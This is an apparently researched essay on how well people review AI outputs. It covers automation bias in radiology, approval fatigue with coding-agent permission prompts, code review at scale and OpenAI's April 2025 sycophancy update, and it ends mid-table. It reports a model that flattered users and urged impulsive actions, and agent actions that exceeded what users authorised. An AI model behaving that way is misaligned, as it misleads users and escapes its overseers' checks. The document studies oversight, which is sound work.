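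Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medication, a second gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth concerned a child with the typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but offered general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged that omission. At least 13 physicians also missed the typo, even though, unlike the omission, it was visible in the draft.

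Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A product log would record those edits as corrections. Physicians edited 55% to 65% of the faulty drafts but fixed the error in only about a third of them, so an operator who counted every edit of a faulty draft as a caught error would overstate the detection rate by at least 60%.

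The physicians noticed little of this. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Asking reviewers whether they are checking properly is therefore unlikely to reveal inadequate checking.

The study is small, with doctors from one region making 80 decisions on faulty drafts for fictitious patients. Every doctor worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing from scratch. A hurried doctor might have mistaken the sick child's illness for stomach flu even without a draft. The figures measure how well doctors remove errors from drafts, which is what an operator needs to know, but they don't show that the drafts caused the mistakes.

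### Automation bias

To show that a suggestion misleads people, researchers have to compare the judgments people make when the suggestion is right, wrong or absent. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied this tendency by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

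Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an operator who saw only those cases would have had no reason to prefer the experienced readers. Their accuracy differed much only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced group then got more than half of the images wrong.

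Sánchez warns against treating these percentages as estimates for a real clinic. The error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the reading. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% of the images correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60.

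A smaller experiment included the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false finding. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The contrast with Dratsch's experienced radiologists may be due to chance, since there were so few readers, or it may be easier to dismiss a marked spot on a vessel than to replace a suggested grade with the one next to it on a scale.

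People can also rely on an AI when it marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Similarly, a support agent who reads a fluent draft about refunds that omits the rule about returning the item may be less likely to remember the rule than one who writes the reply from scratch.

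This problem may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A reviewer might therefore be about as easy to mislead if a junior colleague wrote the drafts instead of the AI.

### Fatigue and rare errors

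Automation bias can mislead a rested reviewer on the first case of the day, whereas fatigue builds up, so that a reviewer misses an error at four o'clock that they would have caught at nine. With permission prompts, the problem is more repetition than tiredness. Answering "yes" dozens of times turns the click into a habit, often called approval fatigue. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation. But a tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has also learned that dangerous ones are rare, and that alone can make people miss them.

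Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching for objects in cluttered pictures miss a larger share of them when they are rare. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later studies found it in students, baggage screeners and radiologists.

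A more accurate AI feature makes errors rarer, so its reviewers should become worse at catching the ones that remain, but fewer errors should still get through. At Wolfe's rates, people checking 10,000 pictures would miss 350 of 5,000 targets in the common condition and 30 of 100 in the rare condition. That is a 50-fold drop in targets but only about a 12-fold drop in misses. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, however, people have less reason to exert themselves as the AI gets better, so a strong algorithm may lead to a worse combined result than a weaker one.

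The frequency of each kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Support staff may become good at catching wrong refund dates, which come up every day, and still overlook another customer's address, which comes up twice a year. The overall detection rate would barely reflect the missed addresses, because most of the errors would be wrong refund dates.

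*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier research attributes most of the effect to a shift in people's decision threshold. When targets are rare, people can still tell a target from its surroundings about as well, but they demand more evidence before they report one. The leading model adds a quitting threshold, the point at which a person stops searching and answers that nothing is there. Both thresholds have counterparts in reviewing drafts. A reviewer may find a sentence slightly odd but let it pass because the drafts are nearly always right, or may stop reading after the first paragraph.

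The laboratory effect may not carry over fully to support staff. Caruso and colleagues point to studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people were more reluctant to report targets when these were rare, but only if they were told after each case whether they had been right. Such feedback teaches people how rare the targets are, and support staff seldom get it. They may infer this from the absence of complaints, but that is a weaker signal. Reading a text also differs from searching a picture.

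These mechanisms call for different remedies. If fatigue causes the misses, shorter sessions and breaks should help, but a well-rested reviewer will still miss errors that seem too rare to look for. Anthropic's result doesn't show which mechanism was at work, because testers' expectation that prompts would be harmless grew along with the number of prompts they had seen. To separate the two, an experiment would need to show some testers several dangerous commands early on and show others none. Neither mechanism explains much in Dratsch's and Biro's studies, where the tasks were short and errors made up 30% of the main set of mammograms and 22% of the messages. Biro and colleagues suggested that the many good drafts had made the physicians less vigilant, but 18 messages left little time for this effect to build up.

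Over months, reviewers may also lose the skill they need for checking. Sánchez discusses a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the loss is real, a reviewer can read every draft as carefully as before and still catch fewer errors.

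### What explanations do to deference

Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested whether an AI helps reviewers by giving its reasons. According to Harvard Business School, 228 people (72 experts and 156 non-experts) screened 48 entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

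People deferred more when the AI gave a rationale, even when its recommendation was wrong. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the researchers concluded that AI systems that explain themselves may lead to worse decisions than systems that only recommend. According to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, evaluators turned down promising ideas that the AI had rejected and let through ideas that independent experts considered poor. Both groups with AI still outperformed the group without it, so the finding is an argument against adding a rationale, not against using AI recommendations.

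An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), reports more hopeful evidence from evaluators' mouse movements. Evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to fail an idea on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when the AI gave a rationale. The two findings are compatible because a rationale gives people who want to check a recommendation something to examine, but gives everyone else a reason not to check. Evaluators who looked closely may already have had doubts, though, so the mouse data don't prove that looking closely caused the overrides.

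Wrong recommendations are also harder to identify in this experiment than in the others, because nobody yet knows which of the 48 ideas will improve anyone's health. The researchers relied on the verdicts of independent experts, so an evaluator who sided with the AI against those experts was not necessarily mistaken. The experiment gives stronger evidence about deference to the AI. It means that an operator who adds a line of reasoning to each draft can raise the approval rate without improving the drafts.

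### When people change what was right

Reviewers can also reject good advice or make it worse. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion and names it alongside automation bias. Discussions of rubber-stamping can easily overlook it, because a reviewer who changes many drafts appears conscientious.

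In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured how people's changes to recommendations affect accuracy. They asked 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, to read 20 short profiles of American high-school students and predict each student's percentile in a national maths test. Participants could choose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that never differed by more than two percentiles between the two sources, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the chosen recommendation became the final answer. The other 184 could change the recommendation, which the software had already filled in, or submit it as it was. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

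The group that could change recommendations did so in 63% of cases, which doesn't look like rubber-stamping. But their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the 17.4 for the group that couldn't intervene. More importantly, they changed the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by a smaller amount when they did (9.6 percentiles on average against 11.3).

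These reviewers were slightly less likely to change a bad recommendation than a tolerable one. If the model got worse, they would therefore make slightly fewer changes, and an operator tracking the change rate would mistake the decline in quality for an improvement.

Sele and Chugunova also looked for automation bias. Participants were as likely to adjust the model's recommendations as the other person's, but when they did, they moved the model's by about 0.9 percentiles less. This effect is far weaker than in the radiology experiments. The participants had no special knowledge of American schools, though, and saw only the facts the model had used, so they had little basis for spotting its mistakes. A support agent who has just spoken to the customer has information that the AI lacks, so the agent's changes are more likely to be improvements.

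A trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that doctors may fail to use good advice. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. Those with access had a median score of 76% and those without had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

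People who review cases with AI support can make more errors of one kind and fewer of another. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists spent an average of 13 seconds on the two readings of an examination when they had AI support, compared with 21 seconds without it. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%, so they missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. The test set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. An observer who saw only the reading times might conclude that the radiologists had become careless, and would miss the drop in false alarms.

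Large trials in real clinics complement experiments that plant errors, which measure how people respond to a wrong output but can't establish how often a feature produces one. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard procedure, and did not raise the rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings. Radiologists who can be misled by a wrong suggestion may still do better with the AI overall if wrong suggestions are rare enough.

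### Training, delays and a first answer of one's own

In *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a page from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch recommended several remedies that his mammography experiment had not tested. They include showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making sure that they feel accountable for their decisions.

In a trial that Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, to receive either a language model's normal suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though they could choose whether to consult the model. The course therefore didn't fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

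Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether making people wait before they respond prevents hasty clicks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a delay did not eliminate the effect. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Rich and colleagues in which a delay did reduce the shift in people's threshold. Both results can be true, since a delay may reduce the problem without removing it. A reviewer who expects nothing wrong can wait without checking. Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly also had disappointing results. Performance did not improve when eye trackers showed people in real time which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

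Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, simulated decisions about criminal defendants and varied whether participants saw the supposed AI's verdict before or after giving their own. Wrong verdicts did more harm when participants saw them first. Answering first adds only seconds to a classification task, but writing a support reply first would defeat the purpose of the AI's draft. A team could instead ask for a smaller commitment, such as the number of days a refund should take, before showing the draft.

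People who first judge a case on their own may still accept an AI's output without checking it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) studied radiology residents who rated mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI output. They gave varied reasons for changing a rating, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Some may have become more confident without looking at the image again.

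The written justifications in *Think Before You Accept* did better, because they mainly reduced the acceptance of flawed suggestions. Any remedy should be judged by this selectivity, because it is easy to make people reject more of everything. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people were missing. People, who are usually reluctant to report cancer, became too ready to report it.

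Becker and colleagues improved detection without that drawback. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. In some blocks the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the real targets, for which they received no feedback, while false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. They also took longer to decide that no target was present, 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76.

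Further experiments suggested that the known targets helped mainly by making Ts seem more common, rather than through the feedback. Eye tracking showed that the students had become better at directing their attention to shapes that resembled the target, but didn't inspect more letters. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. A support team whose planted errors are all wrong refund dates may therefore get no better at noticing a leaked address.

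## What product logs and user ratings show

Unlike experimenters, companies and researchers who publish figures from real use mostly can't count the errors people missed, but they can describe how people behave over months with their own projects and patients. Comparing a rate with a second one, or recalculating it with a different denominator, can narrow down what it means.

### Permission prompts and plans

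Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic.

Users of Claude Code refuse plans 13 times as often as single commands. Together, the two rates make it unlikely that users simply agree to whatever Claude Code proposes, though neither is much evidence alone.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users approve them reflexively. Users reject plans more often than prompts, which fits this explanation, but attentive users would do the same. A plan comes before the work, when changing direction takes little effort, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another. A permission prompt usually concerns one step of a task the user has already requested. The people who work with plans may also be more careful than users overall.

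An approval rate of 97% may even be too low if danger is the only reason to reject a command. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejected only that command would approve 99.9% of commands. Real users reject 30 in 1,000, so at least 29 of those rejections must have another reason, such as the user finding the command pointless. If users caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the 1,053 testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the approval rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher than if they caught them all.

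Dangerous commands are probably rare, though the available figure comes from a different setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents (AI systems that can use tools, such as those for running code or sending messages) that customers had built on the company's models. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions, and some may have been simulated.

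Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. If prompts were counted the same way in both posts, rejections fell from 7% to 3% of prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say why.

### Commands without a prompt

The 97% covers only the commands for which a prompt appeared. Users can write allow-rules, which let every command of a certain kind run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands (text commands to the operating system), and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules are narrow, but Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules allow, for example, any Python program. The latter rules are almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions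 start in a mode that skips permission prompts entirely.

Such rules can move the approval rate in a misleading direction. Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands, rejects 30, and then writes a rule that covers 800 of the 1,000, including 10 they rejected. In the next 1,000 similar commands, the user sees 200 prompts and rejects 20. The approval rate falls from 97% to 90%, which makes the user look stricter, although they now see only a fifth of the commands. Reports of the approval rate should therefore include the share of all actions that reached a person.

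Anthropic also compared harm with and without manual approval. Between May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live service's database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. The share was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

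These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose 63 of 10,000 sessions in each mode contained serious harm and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the pipeline flagged many auto-mode sessions because of dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocked.

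Users also chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may prefer manual approval. In a manual session, a broad allow-rule may have let the harmful command run without a prompt, so no reviewer had a chance to catch it. The comparison comes from real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and auto mode judged the same commands.

Anthropic also used production records in one of its tests of auto mode. In its earlier post, it reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' assistants and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test could not include overreaches that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate may be higher if people and the classifier tend to overlook the same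 things. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve every action.

### New and experienced users

People may also change how they supervise an assistant as they get to know it. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. This increase alone does not show that experience makes people careless.

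However, the study also found that more experienced users interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when the assistant starts working until it stops). Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the assistant work and step in when something goes wrong. Interrupting takes more initiative than answering a prompt, so the higher rate is some evidence that experienced users are watching.

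Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt, so the interruption rate per turn can rise while the rate per minute stays the same.

The two groups may also contain different kinds of users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently than other users from their first week.

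An interruption doesn't always mean that the assistant made a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the assistant was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Interruptions also measure attention only where people can see and judge what the assistant is doing while it works. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the same shift may be slower or look different in other fields.

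Among the company's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The assistant may have improved, or staff may have become less attentive. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which supports the first explanation, although Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded.

On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approvals and edits therefore seem to be least common on complex tasks, where an outsider would most want them.

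### Drafts that nobody used

In customer support or medicine, a person usually decides on each draft before it goes out, so the approval log should cover more of the work. But the log can include many drafts for messages that needed no reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City, from October 2023 to August 2024. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%, but the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response.

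NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a total of more than 55,000 messages and says that professionals chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of the cases where the system showed them a draft. This figure is most naturally read as a share of replies. If staff answered 2,000 of 10,000 messages with drafts, they would have started from the draft 388 times, using 3.9% of all drafts. Someone who mistook 19.4% for the share of all drafts would calculate that 1,940 of the 2,000 replies, or 97%, began with the AI's text.

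| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often did staff who replied start from the draft? | 388 of 2,000 | 19.4% |
| How much of the AI's output did anyone use? | 388 of 10,000 | 3.9% |
| What would the first figure be if 19.4% referred to all drafts? | 1,940 of 2,000 | 97% |

An operator who wants to know whether clinicians like the drafts needs the first figure. The second is more relevant to the cost of running the feature, and the operator could improve it without changing the model by drafting replies only for messages likely to need one.

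Neither figure measures how many drafts were wrong. A good draft may go unused because the message only says thank you and needs no answer. The researchers' possible reasons for low use included a poor fit with clinical routines and the effort of reviewing a constant stream of AI text. Physicians also preferred concise, neutral drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones, so an accurate draft could suit one group and be too long or too cold for the other.

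Other evidence also suggests that clinicians leave many usable drafts unused. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, summarise a study by Small and colleagues in which 16 primary care physicians rated AI drafts that clinicians had not seen in practice. The physicians rated the AI drafts usable about as often as replies written by health professionals. Yet in three American pilots in the review, clinicians used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. That rate is alarming for a medical product, but far lower than the 80% to 88% of drafts that clinicians in the pilots left unused.

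In the pilot with 17.5% use, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts unedited or with little editing. After the team revised its instructions to the model, thumbs-down ratings became less frequent but use stayed the same. Someone watching only one of these signals would have missed either the improvement or the lack of any increase in use. Use rose to 35.8% in a later phase, but by then the pilot had added 17 nurses to the 27 physicians. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined its instructions. That increase is easier to attribute to the drafts, though staff also had more time to get used to the feature.

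Unused drafts also take up time. According to NYU Tandon, replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for those written from scratch. If each of the 388 replies that used a draft saved 24 seconds, staff would save about two and a half hours per 10,000 messages. Spending one second looking at each of the other 9,612 drafts would use up all of that time. The saving is also uncertain, because staff decided when to use a draft and may have done so for the easier messages. In another trial that Hu and colleagues cite, physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and wrote longer replies in about the same time as before.

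### Accepted code and kept code

Researchers can check what happened to an AI code suggestion after a programmer accepted it, because code, unlike a clinician's sent reply, stays in files whose history the software records. These later checks matter because many coding tools count a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses a key, before they have run the code or perhaps even read it closely.

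*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined about 53,600 records of what programmers did after accepting a suggestion. Most edits came within 15 minutes, and programmers tended either to keep nearly all of the suggestion or to remove it completely. They removed it in 31% of the records, according to a later paper, *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026). A log that recorded only acceptances would count these removed suggestions as successes.

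The later paper found even lower retention in a smaller sample. Programmers accepted 452 autocomplete suggestions, but left only 13.7% of them unchanged in the final program and discarded 62.2% entirely. They also copied 238 pieces of code from a chat, of which they discarded 81.1% and kept none unchanged. Writers who worked with AI kept far more of its output. By the final document, they had deleted 7.2% of the characters the AI inserted, compared with 9.6% of their own.

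One possible reason is that faulty code often fails when the programmer runs it, while a faulty paragraph causes no error message. If so, a high approval rate for emails or reports deserves more suspicion than the same rate for code. But the paper notes that the writers and programmers were different people with different tasks, and that the AI's suggestions differed in length. The measures also differ, since changing one character means a code suggestion no longer counts as intact, but a paragraph with the same edit still counts as almost fully retained. The writers may also have chosen short suggestions carefully, in which case keeping them was sensible.

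Programmers continue to change AI-generated code after adding it to their projects. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74% of the AI-generated code they had added, and the code remained unchanged for about 15 days on average. An operator who measured retention after an hour would miss most of these changes. But programmers also rewrite code because requirements have changed or to tidy the formatting, so 74% is not an error rate.

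Comparing AI code with human code from the same projects helps separate ordinary maintenance from problems with the AI. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version of the code. Developers did not modify code from AI agents sooner than human code, and they modified code from supervised assistants, mainly GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, later. Their reasons for changing AI code were much the same as for human code.

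These results are evidence against what the follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), calls the "disposable code" hypothesis, the idea that people merge AI code quickly and soon have to replace it. However, the supervised assistants had an advantage only when every pull request had the same weight. If every line counts equally, a pull request with 5,000 lines counts 100 times as much as one with 50, and a few very large ones can decide the result. Long survival doesn't prove quality either, since people may leave code alone because they don't understand it or because nobody uses that part of the program.

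### Twice as many pull requests

Whether anyone has read the code matters more when its volume grows faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers each opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

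The researchers found no sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces to raise their pull request counts, although such a count is an obvious candidate for Goodhart's law. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Output changed little on the date of the announcement and rose mainly after each developer started using AI.

| | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
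| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A manager who followed only output, merges and reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) would have seen a clear success. The share of reverts stayed flat or fell slightly, and He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat. But a fall in the merge rate from 91% to 85% means that the share of pull requests nobody merged rose by two thirds, from 9% to 15%. Authors may have abandoned some of these themselves, so an unmerged pull request doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer objected.

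Meanwhile, each reviewer's load doubled. Rough estimates from the percentages and monthly output show that about 8 of a developer's pull requests a month used to receive a written comment from a human reviewer, and about 9 did at the end. The number without any human review rose from about 2 to 14. Reviewers were therefore commenting on about as many pull requests per developer as before, but these made up a much smaller share of the total. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

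A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing to criticise. Part of the decline in human review was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Human review became less common across the company, not just for AI-written code. AI-written pull requests were no less likely to receive a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments.

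The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If weaker review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, developers should have had to revert more of them. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it. Developers revert 1% of all changes if 2% are faulty and they notice and revert half of those, but also if 4% are faulty and they notice and revert a quarter. So the revert rate can stay flat while faults double, if people also examine the code less. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

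He and his colleagues looked for such repairs. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests in the same analysis, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They then checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes were especially likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week. These developers opened more fixes, but also more new features, and the difference between the two increases was only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The check would miss a fix made by a colleague or a month later. The researchers conclude that they cannot rule out harm to quality, because their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

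The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits and had many new code repositories, so its output probably grew more than it would elsewhere. The decline in review varies with the setting and with how researchers count it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that the share of pull requests without signs of AI use that received a human review stayed at about 80% throughout the study. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for most of the gap. In open source, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code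 passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, which is the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

User ratings can mislead, even though a thumbs-down seems to record something an approval log doesn't, the user's opinion of the answer. In April 2025, ratings contributed to a faulty update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail which signals the company had and what it did with them.

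OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined the new reward for good user ratings with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the ratings probably amplified the resulting sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

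Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their tests, partly because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No evaluation before release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' unease, and it launched the update.

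The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

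The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating the company had just used in training. A model that has learned to earn approval should score well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Users also rate an answer within moments of getting it, before they can regret a rash decision it encouraged. A larger test with the same measures would have estimated users' approval more precisely without showing whether they were right to approve.

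This case doesn't show that expert unease should always outweigh good numbers. It became public because the testers had a point, and OpenAI doesn't report how often similar doubts before other launches proved unfounded. OpenAI also monitored user feedback over the weekend, so that feedback may have helped reveal the problem it had helped create. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback, which could help the company learn why people object to an answer as well as how many do.

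## Override, sign-off and appeal records in public services and health care

When an automated score affects someone's benefits, parole or police protection, an official usually has to confirm or replace it. The share of scores that officials replace, often called the override rate, corresponds to the change rate of a drafting feature. In three well-documented European systems, officials rarely replaced the score, even though they had training and knew that a mistake could do serious harm.

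| System | How it calculates the result | Share of results that staff kept | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
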